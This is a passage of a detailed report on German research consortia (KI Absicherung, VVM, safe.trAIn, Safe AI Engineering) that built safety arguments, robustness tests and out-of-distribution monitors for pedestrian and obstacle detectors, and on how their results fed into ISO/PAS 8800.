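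Checking coverage also requires the formal description of the input space. Bosch wrote software to export it from an existing model as ten partial ontologies (machine-readable descriptions of things and their relations), and Valeo merged them into one. The partners worked out some of the dependencies in detail, including one involving the probability that a pedestrian is wearing sunglasses.

### The brittleness workstream

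Valeo provided the safety buddy for the workstream on brittleness, and in the first half of 2022 it ran four workshops with the developers of the relevant methods. The workshops produced two arguments. One covered development and had to show that each hardening method made the network more robust with negligible side effects. It included a Volkswagen method based on AugMix and an FZI method based on adversarial training. AugMix alters each training image in several random ways, blends the altered versions with the original, and trains the network to give similar answers for all of them. Adversarial training trains the network on images deliberately altered to fool it.

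The other argument relied on assessing finished networks. The partners ran a network on clean images, ran it again on artificially disturbed versions of them, and compared its performance. They applied this method three times, with tools from three companies.

| Tool | Company | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Testing Framework | Merantix | Sun and brightness |
| Distorted Images Assessment | Opel | Random noise |
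| Corruption Framework | neurocat | Local motion blur |

The partners compared two networks, a baseline and one hardened with AugMix. Nagel's account of the comparison contains no scores, so it does not show how much AugMix helped or whether it helped equally against all three disturbances. The pattern itself is the more definite result. The partners improved it after using it three times, and any company can apply it to its own network.

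Without scores, outsiders cannot check whether the comparison meets Schwalbe's conditions for performance claims, such as statistical significance and representative test data. A small drop in performance is also reassuring only if the network reaches a minimum level of performance. A network that finds 90 per cent of pedestrians on clean images and 75 per cent on noisy ones loses more than one that drops from 60 to 58 per cent, but it is the better detector on both. Artificial disturbances are also simpler than real ones. Low sun, for example, throws long shadows and dazzles the camera lens, effects that brightening every pixel does not reproduce. And if the alterations in the training resemble those in the test, a good result is weak evidence of how the network would handle unfamiliar disturbances.

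### Valeo's test of Bosch's autoencoder

The clearest negative result in Nagel's report concerns an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a code and then tries to rebuild the image from it. An autoencoder learns on familiar images, so it should rebuild those well and unfamiliar ones badly. A car could run one alongside the detector and treat a large rebuilding error as a warning. Bosch had developed a variational autoencoder, which encodes each image as a probability distribution. An early trial version of the safety argument used it as evidence that the car would notice unfamiliar scenes, although nobody had yet shown that it could.

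Valeo tested it in the second half of 2020. The project's own images varied too little in weather and light, so Valeo used Synthia, a set of synthetic street scenes that includes fog, rain, night and all four seasons.

1. Valeo adapted Bosch's code slightly to the size of the Synthia images and trained the autoencoder on scenes at dawn, for 15 passes through the data. Dawn was thus the familiar condition.
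2. It then ran the autoencoder on dawn scenes from other sequences, which should count as familiar, and on scenes with winter nights, autumn, rain and light rain, which should not.
3. It calculated the rebuilding error for every image and compared the distributions for the familiar and unfamiliar scenes.

Valeo could not tell from the error which condition an image came from, so it tried other measures. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of the code and the binary cross-entropy of the rebuilt image gave similar results. Valeo also measured how far an image's code lay from those of its nearest neighbours. It first used the z-score distance, which FZI was using in the project, with 1, 5, 10 and 20 neighbours and 1,000 images of each kind, and then the Manhattan and Euclidean distances with 10 neighbours. The familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped too much every time.

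In a last check, Valeo trained DeepLabV3+, the network that assigns each pixel to a category, on the same dawn scenes. The network's output on the unfamiliar scenes was unusable, so a warning would have been valuable there. Valeo's staff inspected about 50 further images by eye and found no connection between the places where the autoencoder rebuilt the image badly and the output of DeepLabV3+. Valeo concluded that it could not confirm that the autoencoder was effective for its intended use.

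This test covered one autoencoder on one dataset with one familiar condition. The size of the code may partly explain the result. Valeo's version turned an image of 768 by 1,280 pixels into a code with 512 × 29 × 48, or about 713,000, average values, roughly a quarter of the 2.9 million values in a colour image of this size. A code this large may let an autoencoder learn to copy almost any image, familiar or not, so a smaller one might have worked better. The result is therefore much stronger evidence against this design than against the general idea.

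It is still good evidence for the value of a consortium. Bosch and Valeo would not normally give a rival the code of an unproven safety monitor. In the project, Valeo had the code, its work plan included checking whether other partners' methods worked, and it had no product that depended on a good result. The finding came about 18 months before the project ended, early enough for the partners to change their plans, and may have saved several of them from trying the same thing separately.

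However, Valeo was a rival and had little reason to spend months adjusting Bosch's autoencoder until it worked, so a fair procedure would let the developer respond and suggest a second test. Outsiders also gain less than members, because the result is in the middle of a 169-page report in German, where few of them will look.

Valeo found that testing each method separately took a lot of effort. In the first half of 2021, it started building benchmarks that the partners could use to compare several methods at once.

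### Combining several pieces of evidence

The partners also had to decide how much confidence several imperfect tests together justify. A single probability is not ideal for this. If an expert is 70 per cent sure that a network copes with noise, the other 30 per cent could reflect evidence against the claim or only a shortage of evidence.

Dempster-Shafer theory separates these two cases. The expert divides a total "mass" of 1 among three options: the claim is true ("safe"), the claim is false ("unsafe"), or the test is inconclusive ("undecided"). The mass on "safe" is the lower limit of support for the claim, the combined mass on "safe" and "undecided" is the upper limit, and the gap between them shows how much is still unknown. Valeo and its partners compared this theory with Bayesian networks, which use single probabilities. Valeo then built a three-step procedure on the theory. First,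 experts judge the sub-claims, and their judgements are converted into masses. Second, a formula combines these into masses for the top claim. Third, the result is converted into a verdict on whether to accept the top claim, with a statement of how certain the verdict is.

An invented case shows how the standard formula, Dempster's rule, combines two tests of the same claim. Test A gives masses of 0.7 for safe, 0.1 for unsafe and 0.2 for undecided. Test B gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The rule multiplies every mass of one test by every mass of the other:

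| | B: safe 0.6 | B: unsafe 0.2 | B: undecided 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: safe 0.7** | 0.42 safe | 0.14 conflict | 0.14 safe |
| **A: unsafe 0.1** | 0.06 conflict | 0.02 unsafe | 0.02 unsafe |
| **A: undecided 0.2** | 0.12 safe | 0.04 unsafe | 0.04 undecided |

Where one test is undecided, the other one determines the outcome. Where the tests contradict each other, the product counts as conflict, which here adds up to 0.14 + 0.06 = 0.20. The rule discards the conflict and divides everything else by the remaining 0.80:

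- safe: (0.42 + 0.14 + 0.12) / 0.80 = 0.85
- unsafe: (0.02 + 0.02 + 0.04) / 0.80 = 0.10
- undecided: 0.04 / 0.80 = 0.05

Two moderately convincing tests have thus produced a rather convincing result. This is reasonable if the tests are independent, as Dempster's rule assumes. But if both tests use the same synthetic images, and the pedestrians in them stand out from the background more sharply than real ones do, both will overestimate safety for the same reason. The second test then adds much less evidence than an independent test would. In the extreme case, where somebody enters test A twice by mistake, the mass on "safe" rises from 0.70 to about 0.90 without any new evidence.

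One remedy is to apply the shared doubt once, after combining the tests. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the synthetic images are too unrealistic to provide any evidence about real streets, the experts should move a fifth of every combined mass to "undecided", which leaves 0.68 for safe, 0.08 for unsafe and 0.24 for undecided. If they instead mark down each test by a fifth before combining them, they treat one doubt as two independent ones, and the mass on "safe" comes out too high, at 0.74.

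Valeo's first worked example tested each of two kinds of disturbance on two datasets. Using two datasets helps to the extent that their faults differ. Two companies produced the project's synthetic images, but both followed the consortium's specifications, so even their images were probably not independent in the sense the rule requires.

In the final six months, Valeo applied its procedure to the brittleness workstream. It used experimental results to rate two networks against two kinds of disturbance, each at three strengths. Nagel does not give the masses, which would be worth publishing because the initial expert judgements largely determine the verdict.

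### Limits of the tests

The lack of variety in the project's images, which led Valeo to use Synthia in 2020, affects the safety argument as well as the autoencoder, because an argument that covers rain or dusk needs test images showing those conditions. Artificial disturbances can fill part of the gap, but only for effects that somebody has thought of and can imitate.

The safety argument also has a gap between the accident and the test evidence. The unsafe control action concerns braking, but in mid-2021 the test results mainly concerned detecting pedestrians in two-dimensional images. An emergency brake also needs the distance to the person and an estimate of where that person is going. A car can misjudge the distance by ten metres even when the detector draws a perfect box around the person. The partners largely ignored the components that produce these estimates, and Valeo planned to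 assume fictitious algorithms in their place when it estimated what the test results would mean for the whole function. The argument's conclusions about the car's behaviour therefore depend on assumptions about software that the project did not test.

Another problem is that training a network involves random choices, so two networks with the same design and data will score slightly differently. If a hardened network beats a baseline network in a single comparison, the hardening method may have worked, or the training run may have been lucky. Benchmarks usually report a single score per method without accounting for this variation. The brittleness workstream also compared just one baseline network with one hardened network.

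The obvious solution is to train each network several times, but that takes a lot of computing time. Valeo looked for a faster method using DeepLabV3+ and BDD100K, a public driving dataset. It trained four networks from scratch to see how much their scores varied. Then, starting from a finished network, it abruptly raised the learning rate (the size of the training steps), lowered it again over five passes through the data, and saved the result. Three of these cycles produced three more networks in 15 passes total.

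The shortcut networks' scores varied less than those of the networks trained from scratch, sometimes much less. Anyone relying on the shortcut would therefore underestimate the role of chance and mistake some lucky results for real improvements. In 2022 Valeo tried other learning rates and cycle lengths, but none matched the five networks it had by then trained from scratch. Nagel adds that five networks per setting were probably too few to even out the outliers. The result is modest, but it is a useful warning because many claims in the field depend on one training run.

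### Which misses matter most

The lack of a safety-relevant metric affects every other concern on the list, because every test needs a score. Most detection scores start with how much the predicted box overlaps the true one. A detection counts as correct if the overlap is above a threshold, and if no predicted box overlaps enough, the network has missed the person. Engineers typically count all misses equally, and often give a false alarm the same weight.

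A plain miss rate can favour the more dangerous detector. Suppose two detectors see the same 1,000 pedestrians. The first misses 20, all far away on the pavement. The second misses only 10, but all are in the zone where the car has to brake at once. The second detector has half the miss rate, but a safety-weighted metric would rank the first higher because it weights each miss by how dangerous it is, for instance using the person's distance, speed and direction. The project's definition of a relevant pedestrian is a simple version of this, giving relevant people a weight of one and everyone else zero.

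Choosing the weights is partly a matter of judgement, and a company can make its detector look better by choosing them after seeing the results. A consortium could help by agreeing on the weights beforehand, so that no single member controls them.

Averages can also hide a group of people whom the network often fails to detect. One analysis of the synthetic images compared each person's height in pixels with how well a network had detected that person. The network mostly detected taller figures better, but the tall figures it detected poorly included people riding bicycles, which suggested that it might have a problem with cyclists in particular. A metric weighted only by distance would not have pointed to this, so engineers also need to break the results down by type of person.

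A well-chosen metric only measures how serious a detector's misses are, and engineers also need to know why they happen. Patrick Feifel, who co-wrote the 2021 survey, continued to work on that question. His doctoral thesis at the University of Oldenburg, *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks* (Feifel, 2025), deals with camera-based detectors designed to let people follow how they reach a result. This relates to the concern about incomprehensible behaviour. He defended the thesis in December 2025, three and a half years after the project ended.

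## Related German projects on cars and trains

Many of KI Absicherung's partners also worked in other publicly funded safety projects. If methods accumulate from one consortium to the next, a new project should be able to start from earlier projects' results and get further than they did.

### PEGASUS and VVM: testing the whole car

PEGASUS, which ran from 2016 to 2019, dealt with how to test a complete automated car, mainly on motorways. Of its two successors, SET Level worked on simulation, and Verification and Validation Methods (VVM) extended the approach to city traffic, which cyclists, pedestrians and blocked views make harder to predict. As Edwards (2024) reports in *German industry proposes new development standard for safe automated driving*, the economics ministry funded VVM, which came out of the same VDA initiative as KI Absicherung. Bosch coordinated the project's 21 partners,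 with BMW as co-coordinator, and they presented their results in early 2024 after four years.

The projects needed an alternative to simply driving a lot. Suppose human drivers have a fatal crash once every 200 million kilometres. To be 95 per cent confident that an automated car is no worse, its maker would have to drive it about 600 million kilometres without a fatal crash, and start again after every major software change. Scenario-based testing replaces most of that distance with selected situations:

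1. Engineers record real traffic and pick out situations that recur, such as a car cutting in from the next lane.
2. They replace the recorded numbers with ranges. The result is a "logical scenario", with adjustable values for the gap, the two speeds and so on.
3. They choose values from these ranges, run the automated car's software through each resulting case in a simulator, and repeat some cases on a test track.
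4. They combine the results with how often each case occurs on real roads, and argue that the scenarios together cover the car's operational design domain (ODD).

For example, an automated car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) when another car cuts in 20 metres ahead at a steady 20 m/s. The gap closes at 10 m/s, so if the automated car takes half a second to react, it has 15 metres left and must brake at 10² / (2 × 15), or about 3.3 m/s², which is easy. If the other car cuts in only 10 metres ahead, the automated car must brake at 10 m/s², which is more than most cars can manage. A car that can brake at 8 m/s² needs a gap of at least about 11 metres. Engineers can then check how often drivers cut in more closely than that, and whether a careful human would have avoided the crash.

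The coverage argument is the weakest step. The list of scenarios may be incomplete, and the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of parameters. With ten values for each parameter, five parameters produce 100,000 cases to simulate, and ten produce ten billion. Engineers therefore have to leave some parameters out and justify their choice.

VVM adopted PEGASUS's way of dividing up an ODD and built a whole development process around it. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Expanding the classical V-model for the development of complex systems incorporating AI*, describe this process as an extension of the V-model. In the traditional V-model, engineers work down one arm of a V from requirements to detailed design, then up the other from component tests to tests of the whole system. VVM's version has these main steps, here with an invented example of a junction where a parked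 van hides the cycle path:

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Describe everything relevant in the ODD in one common model | Junctions, cycle paths, parked vehicles |
| Specify how the car should behave, including legal, social and ethical expectations | The law allows 50 km/h, but people expect a driver to slow down when the view is blocked |
| Identify hazards | A cyclist comes out from behind the van |
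| Choose safety measures and decide how much risk may remain | The car drives slowly enough to stop within the distance it can see |
| After building the system, test it with scenarios from the same model | Engineers vary the cyclist's speed and the van's position |
| Assess the remaining risk | Some cyclists ride faster than anyone in the tests |

A safety argument accompanies all the steps. It must address gaps in the specification, in its implementation, and in how well the tests represent real traffic. Because the design and the tests use the same model of the ODD, an engineer can trace a test back to the requirement behind it. Ullrich and colleagues consider VVM the most advanced of the projects that have tried to improve the V-model.

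Neither PEGASUS nor VVM covered learned components in detail. Their scenarios mostly describe traffic in terms of positions, speeds and right of way, whereas a neural network's failures can depend on the colour of a coat or the angle of the sun. In the cut-in example, the calculation assumes that the car detects the other vehicle after half a second, and does not address whether the camera network detects it at all. The VDA initiative ran KI Absicherung largely in parallel with VVM. Dividing the work this way was reasonable, but the results still had to be combined, and KI Absicherung did not test the software between the pedestrian detector and the brakes.

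VVM's results were also less settled than the publicity suggested. Edwards's article, which consists largely of statements by the partners, calls the method a world first but also reports that the authorities had not yet approved it. Germany's 2021 law on driverless vehicles and its 2022 technical rules were both in force before the consortium finished its method for showing that such vehicles are safe.

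Ullrich and colleagues compare VVM with methods that two American companies developed on their own. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, treats its safety assessment before launch as a prediction and checks it against what happens on the road afterwards. Tesla runs new networks silently in customers' cars, uses more than 200 triggers to record moments when a network is probably wrong, and trains further on the recordings. Tesla has published little about the safety argument that would justify letting such a network drive. Both methods depend on a fleet already on the road, which a research consortium does not have.

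### Three sister projects on data and training

The VDA initiative's other AI projects worked on parts of the same problem. DLR's *When AI takes the wheel* (2025) lists KI Delta Learning, KI Data Tooling and KI Wissen (*Wissen* means "knowledge") in the same family as KI Absicherung. KI Delta Learning looked for ways to adapt a trained network to new conditions, such as a different camera, without retraining it from scratch. KI Wissen tried to build existing knowledge, such as traffic rules and physics, into learned functions. KI Data Tooling (April 2020 to December 2023) developed tools for producing synthetic sensor data and metrics for judging its quality. *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht* (Hemion, Hengsbach and colleagues, 2024), the final report of the simulation company dSPACE, describes the company's digital reconstruction of a research junction in Aschaffenburg and the software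 that turns traffic recorded there into logical scenarios.

dSPACE's work on metrics is useful for anyone who tests a network on synthetic images. The obvious approach is to compare a real photograph with its synthetic copy pixel by pixel, but no modeller places every leaf of a tree correctly, and moving cars are never in exactly the same spot. dSPACE therefore also examined metrics that feed both images to a trained network and compare the network's internal values. In another test, it ran an object detector on six street scenes from the public KITTI dataset and on their synthetic copies. In four of the six, the detector scored higher on the synthetic images. But the boxes around objects differed between the two datasets, and dSPACE had to clean them up before repeating the comparison. A difference in scores between real and synthetic images can thus partly be a difference in labelling.

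KI Data Tooling received synthetic data from KI Absicherung, in one of the clearer cases of reuse, but its own data came late. In 2022, two years into the project, dSPACE was still working on tasks that did not need those data, and the partners had to extend the project.

### safe.trAIn: from pedestrians to regional trains

safe.trAIn (January 2022 to March 2025) applied these ideas to regional trains without a driver. Driverless metros have been running for years, but in closed surroundings. On an open railway line there may be people, fallen trees or landslides on the track, and the train driver has to spot them. Railway News' *Driverless Trains* (2022) puts the budget at 23 million euros, partly from the government.

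Siemens led the safe.trAIn consortium. The partner list in TÜV Rheinland's final report, Röhrig (2025), *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht (gem. Nr 8.2 NKBF 98) Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn*, includes software companies, two universities, Fraunhofer, the standards bodies DIN and VDE, and the rival testing companies TÜV Rheinland, TÜV NORD and TÜV SÜD. Siemens Mobility was the only train manufacturer, so safe.trAIn was a weaker test of whether rivals will share than the car projects were. Even so, Siemens Mobility's public final report, Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß, *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, deliberately blurs the diagram of the system's components for confidentiality.

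The partners took a good deal from the car projects. According to Meller and colleagues, the partners spent the first half of the project on detecting people on the track and left large obstacles for the second half, because data and knowledge about people were already available, mainly from the car industry. *safe.trAIn*, Fraunhofer's final report by Weiß, Drabek and colleagues, lists KI Absicherung among the earlier projects Fraunhofer could draw on. Fraunhofer had been a partner in that project, and it again used Goal Structuring Notation for the safety arguments.

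Other parts of the work on cars did not transfer to trains. A train braking at 0.7 metres per second squared needs about 550 metres to stop from 100 km/h, and safe.trAIn's system was supposed to detect obstacles 600 metres away. At that distance, a person appears one-twentieth as tall to the same camera as at 30 metres. Röhrig explains that acceptance criteria from driver-assistance systems were also unsuitable, because the train's system has to replace the driver completely. Even results from another railway project, ATO-Risk, were only partly usable. Its risk analysis relied on a scoring scheme from a German draft standard that has little standing in Europe, so the safe.trAIn partners used an established European method instead.

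Fraunhofer's search for weak spots took extra work to transfer to railway images. The search looks for groups of people whom a detector often misses, so it needs information about each person in the images. KI Absicherung's simulator had supplied this information automatically, but photographs of real railway lines come without it. Fraunhofer therefore cropped every labelled person from the photographs and used CLIP, a publicly available network that matches images with text, to estimate attributes such as age and clothing. An algorithm then searched combinations of up to four attributes for groups with unusually poor detection, and Fraunhofer reported the five weakest. CLIP's labels were accurate on synthetic images but much less so on real ones, especially for accessories and posture, so some of the reported weak spots may not exist and the search may have missed others.

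### The landscape of AI safety concerns

The main method to come out of safe.trAIn turns a list of safety concerns into tests with a yes-or-no answer. Siemens researchers started from published lists, including the 41-author survey from KI Absicherung, and arrived at 22 concerns that applied to the train. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, set out four steps:

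1. A team of safety engineers, AI specialists and railway experts selects the concerns that apply to the system.
2. The team breaks each concern down into concrete goals.
3. For each goal, it writes a "verifiable requirement" that the system either meets or fails.
4. Developers measure the system at the appropriate stage of its life cycle and improve it until it meets the requirement.

The team records all this in a large table that engineers can filter by concern, component or stage of development. The team must justify its own measures, whereas the tables in older safety standards prescribe them.

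Schnitzer and colleagues work through the concern about synthetic data using a track detector, a network that marks which pixels in a camera image belong to the railway track. The developers need simulated near-accidents, but a network might do well on simulated images and badly on real ones. The first goal is that it performs about equally well on both:

|*PI*(real) − *PI*(synthetic)| ≤ *ε*

*PI* is a performance score and *ε* is the largest difference the team will accept. For the score, Schnitzer and colleagues use "intersection over union", the number of pixels that both the network and the human label mark as track, divided by the number that at least one of them marks. If each marks 1,000 pixels and 900 of these overlap, the score is 900 / 1,100, or 0.82. If a detector averaged 0.90 on synthetic images and 0.86 on real ones, it would pass with an *ε* of 0.05, because the averages differ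 by 0.04.

The second goal is that the network processes real and synthetic images in a similar way. Similar scores are not enough, because they depend heavily on which images the team compares. If most of the real images show sunny days and most of the synthetic ones show fog, the weather may hide a real difference or create a false one. Developers therefore record the values inside the network for both kinds of image and check that the two distributions are no further apart than a second limit. This check is closely related to the metrics that dSPACE examined in KI Data Tooling.

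There is a deeper problem with both requirements. The developers need synthetic images for situations where they have no real ones, and they cannot measure the gap without real images. A small gap on ordinary scenes is only weak evidence of a small gap on a scene such as a person lying on the track at dusk.

The method also leaves the team to set the limits, and nobody has a general rule for doing so. Some requirements don't involve a measurement. For deliberate attacks on the network, the team only had to argue that it could ignore them and have experts approve the argument. Its reason was that the risk analysis had found such attacks extremely unlikely. Schnitzer and colleagues also acknowledge that dealing with every concern still gives no estimate of how likely the train is to harm somebody.

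In a later review, Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, report how far the project got with its 22 concerns:

| Result | Number | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens considers existing methods, tests or documentation sufficient | 17 | Among them wrong labels, overfitting, lack of robustness, lack of explainability and an inadequate ODD |
| Not shown to be under control | 2 | Gap between synthetic and real data; unreliability in corner cases |
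| Not examined | 1 | Uncertainty |
| Methods exist, but nobody applied them in the project | 1 | Drift in the data during operation |
| Considered irrelevant | 1 | Changes in what counts as an obstacle, since people will not evolve during a train's service life |

Anyone who worked on KI Absicherung would have known the four open concerns. For corner cases, Zeller and Schnitzer want a monitor that reliably recognises scenes unlike the training data. Bosch's autoencoder was meant to do this, but Valeo found in 2020 that it did not work. Fraunhofer developed another method in safe.trAIn, but the problem was still listed as open in 2025. The safe.trAIn project organised the concerns much better than KI Absicherung had, but it did not resolve the hardest ones.

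### What the assessors concluded

KI Absicherung had no testing company among its 24 partners, but safe.trAIn included TÜV Rheinland and TÜV NORD. Each carried out a trial assessment of the safety argument, and developers had to defend their methods before TÜV experts, according to Geerkens and Sieberichs' *safe.trAIn*, the report of Düsseldorf University of Applied Sciences. The assessors were not fully independent, since they received grants as partners and TÜV Rheinland had led the work on what the argument should prove. This gave them some reason to be lenient, which makes their largely negative verdicts more credible.

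Röhrig reports that the system did not detect obstacles well enough for its intended use. TÜV NORD's *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn* adds that the system did not reach the required range of 600 metres. It was also unclear whether the components performed better together than separately.

The assessors' criticisms of the safety argument are more relevant for other consortia:

- The partners did not fully prove that their measures worked.
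- They did not convincingly justify their acceptance criteria and thresholds.
- The heatmaps that were supposed to explain the network's decisions depended heavily on who was interpreting them.
- It was doubtful whether the tests were large and representative enough.
- Nobody checked the software tools used for training, although an error in such a tool can alter the network in ways that are hard to notice.

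These findings cast doubt on whether some of the 17 concerns that Siemens regarded as manageable are in fact manageable. Zeller and Schnitzer count explainability among them because methods for it exist, while Röhrig questions what the results of those methods prove. They disagree mostly about the standard of proof, and the assessor's view matters more here because a train operator will need an assessor's approval.

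Both companies nevertheless consider the procedure suitable in principle, if developers carry it out more thoroughly. Röhrig describes an addition to the usual safety report for railway technology that seems particularly useful. The report normally has a section showing that the system works correctly, followed by one on the effects of hardware faults. Between them, the partners inserted a "section 2½" for dangerous errors that tests had revealed but developers could not remove. A programmer would normally fix such an error in conventional software, but retraining a network to remove one error may cause others, so the report has to state which errors remain and why the train is still safe.

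Röhrig also warns against expecting a standard method soon. The procedure was so specific to this train that other developers cannot adopt it as it stands, and an assessor has to judge each argument individually, whereas much of the assessment of conventional technology consists of checking compliance with rules. (TÜV companies sell such expert judgement, so they have a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the evidence from the project supports it.) EN 50716, the European standard for railway software, whose German edition appeared in September 2024, recommends against machine learning at all four safety integrity levels. A manufacturer may deviate from it with a good justification, but Röhrig thinks the standard has strengthened the industry's reservations.

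The project's most transferable products are two short specifications published by DIN and its electrotechnical counterpart, DKE. DIN DKE SPEC 99002 defines terms for AI in railway applications, and DIN DKE SPEC 99004 explains how to describe an ODD for trains. According to Weiß and colleagues, many organisations from outside the consortium helped to write them. As in KI Absicherung, the partners completed shared definitions more easily than shared proof.

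Late test data caused some of the problems. It delayed the final safety argument until near the end of the project, so the assessors had to start late even though the partners had extended the project by three months. KI Absicherung and KI Data Tooling had also had late data, so this is perhaps the clearest lesson that the projects failed to pass on.

### Safe AI Engineering, the current successor

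Safe AI Engineering started in March 2025 and is due to end in February 2028. The software company DXC Luxoft and the German Aerospace Center (DLR) lead it. DLR's *Safe AI Engineering* gives a total budget of 34.5 million euros, of which the government pays 17.2 million. The outline is very similar to KI Absicherung's:

| | KI Absicherung | Safe AI Engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 36 months | 36 months |
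| Public share of the budget | 47 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Partners | 24 | 24 |
| Test object | Pedestrian detectors | A pedestrian detector, in three use cases of increasing difficulty |
| Stages covered | Mainly development and testing | Planning, development, testing, use and monitoring |
| Authority or testing company among the partners | None | Federal Highway and Transport Research Institute; TÜV AI.Lab |

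At least ten organisations took part in both projects, including Bosch, Continental, Valeo, ZF, Opel and Intel. Mercedes-Benz has joined, and Volkswagen takes part through its subsidiaries Cariad and Porsche. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe AI Engineering* does not list BMW as a partner.

Choosing a pedestrian detector again helps because the partners know the problem and, if they still have access to the old networks and images, can compare new methods with old results. The first use case consists of static scenes and the last of complex moving traffic. Fraunhofer IKS is also contributing a platform that connects the detector to the rest of a car's driving software in a simulator. This could cover the step from detecting a pedestrian to braking for one, which KI Absicherung left out, and it would put the network through the kind of whole-car test that PEGASUS and VVM developed.

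Fraunhofer IKS states that the project builds on KI Absicherung's results. One likely example is the project's plan to write safety requirements as "design contracts" for individual components and measure how far each component fulfils them, which resembles the safety contracts that Valeo proposed in 2021. The partners can also derive acceptance criteria from ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI safety in road vehicles that did not exist in 2022. The project also adds monitoring of the detector after launch, which addresses a weakness of the earlier projects, as they ended before any car was on the road.

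The authorities have a modest role in the project. The Federal Highway and Transport Research Institute is a partner and advises the transport ministry, but the Federal Motor Transport Authority, which approves vehicles in Germany, is not on the partner list. DLR expects the results to support authorities in approval processes. With the research institute and a TÜV company in the project, the developers should at least learn early which evidence would not convince an official, whereas in safe.trAIn most of the criticism came at the end.

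By December 2026 the partners are 21 months into the project. DLR's and Fraunhofer IKS's accounts describe aims and work packages but include no test results showing whether the new methods outperform the old ones. The aim most relevant to the earlier delays is to structure the partners' databases so that people can use the images and labels independently of the system they were first recorded for. If that works, a later consortium could test its first methods on existing data instead of waiting for its own.

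## How the German findings reached international standards

KI Absicherung's partners hoped to produce what Nagel calls a "code of practice", a way of assuring AI that experts across the industry would accept. A consortium cannot make competitors abroad follow such a code, so the partners planned from the start to work with standards committees. Their main opportunity was ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, a publicly available specification (PAS). ISO published it in December 2024, 65 months after the project began and about 30 months after it ended.

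### From work package to publication

A project result has to go through roughly six steps before it is part of a standard:

1. The project finds out which committees matter. KI Absicherung had a work package for this. The plan was for one carmaker and one supplier to guide it, and for the project office to do most of the work, including a schedule of what to tell which committee.
2. The partners choose results and release them to outsiders. The engineers behind the safety argument and the test plan had to explain the technical content.
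3. Partners' employees join a national committee. DIN's *Normung von KI* (2023), a presentation by the German standards body, describes how such a committee agrees on a German position, which delegates then present at two or three international plenary meetings a year.
4. Experts draft the text in an international working group, which may meet as often as monthly.
5. National standards bodies vote on the draft.
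6. ISO publishes it.

The consortium controls only the first two steps. After that, an engineer from Valeo or Bosch is one of many experts and has to persuade people who never saw the project's data.

DIN's *Road vehicles*, the German record of the work on ISO/PAS 8800, gives September 2021 as the date that work started. The later dates below are from ISO's records.

| Date | KI Absicherung | ISO/PAS 8800 |
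|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2019 | Project starts | |
| 10 September 2021 | 27th of 36 months | Work starts |
| 30 June 2022 | Project ends | Work continues |
| 6 August 2024 | | Date of the draft PAS |
| 17 October 2024 | | Text goes to publication |
| 13 December 2024 | | ISO publishes it |

The specification took 39 months to develop, which is slow for a type of document that ISO offers for urgent market needs. Its development overlapped with the project for less than ten months. From July 2022, KI Absicherung's grant no longer paid anyone to talk to the committee, so partners who stayed involved needed other funding.

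The foreword credits a subcommittee for electrical and electronic components in vehicles and lists no individual authors. The subcommittee's Working Group 14, "Safety and Artificial Intelligence", was responsible for the text. ISO's August 2024 draft lists JISC, the Japanese standards committee, as the subcommittee's secretariat. A secretariat mainly organises meetings and votes, so this role did not give Japan control over the content. Simon Burton, a specialist in the safety of automated driving, led the working group and the specification project. During much of the drafting, he worked at Fraunhofer IKS in Munich, one of KI Absicherung's partners.

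### What a manufacturer has to do

ISO/PAS 8800 applies to AI in the safety-related electronics of mass-produced road vehicles, except mopeds. It extends ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers the limits of functions that work as built. It also covers some AI outside the scope of ISO 21448, such as a program that optimises an engine.

A company with a pedestrian detector would start from a hazard analysis of the whole car, which other standards cover. It would then have to:

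- turn the car's safety requirements into requirements for the network, with metrics and thresholds
- choose an architecture and measures against errors
- specify, build, check and maintain the datasets
- test the network, alone and within the larger system, and analyse the causes of its errors
- establish that the software tools used in development are trustworthy
- argue that the remaining risk is acceptable
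- monitor the cars on the road, re-evaluate the argument periodically, and repeat the approval after retraining.

The specification sets no acceptable miss rate for pedestrians. ISO explains in the introduction that the uses of AI vary too much, and the technology changes too quickly, to set detailed requirements that would ensure an acceptably low risk. Each company therefore has to justify its own thresholds, and the assessors in safe.trAIn found such justifications unconvincing.

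In *Toward a Harmonized Approach*, Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025) cite a requirement in ISO/PAS 8800 to support their view that a manufacturer must explain in a safety argument how its evidence adds up, not just collect it. The group includes engineers from the truck maker MAN and the testing company TÜV SÜD. In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) note that work on the argument under ISO/PAS 8800 continues throughout the system's life, but in their experience carmakers often leave it until just before release. They add that international regulation now requires a safety argument for the approval of automated vehicles, so a specification on how to build one may matter more in practice than its voluntary status suggests.

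### Three tests of influence

Three kinds of evidence could link KI Absicherung to this text: the same people worked on both, both contain the same concepts, or the text cites the project.

There is good evidence that people from the project worked on the standard. Burton led the drafting of ISO/PAS 8800 while working for one of the project's partners. In June 2022 Fraunhofer IAIS announced that the results would go to the ISO/PAS 8800 committee and to ASAM, which issues data standards for vehicle development. Six months later Nagel reported that Valeo and other partners were helping to write the specification. People who have spent three years on a safety argument will presumably use that experience on a committee. But Fraunhofer IAIS and Valeo received grants and had a reason to show that their work mattered, and neither explains what the partners proposed or whether the committee accepted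 it. Large suppliers would probably have sent engineers to the committee without the project, and Burton had already co-written a paper on the safety case for machine learning in automated driving in 2017, two years before the project began.

Many concepts also match, but most of them have an older source that the committee could have used directly:

| KI Absicherung | ISO/PAS 8800 | Possible common source |
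|---|---|---|
| Analysis of the braking function with STPA | Worked STPA example in an annex | STPA itself, which both borrowed |
| Triggering event and network weakness together lead to an unsafe action | Cause-and-effect chain and classes of root causes | ISO 21448 |
| Reusable argument patterns for data and robustness | Example argument pattern for supervised machine learning | Goal Structuring Notation and British work on patterns |
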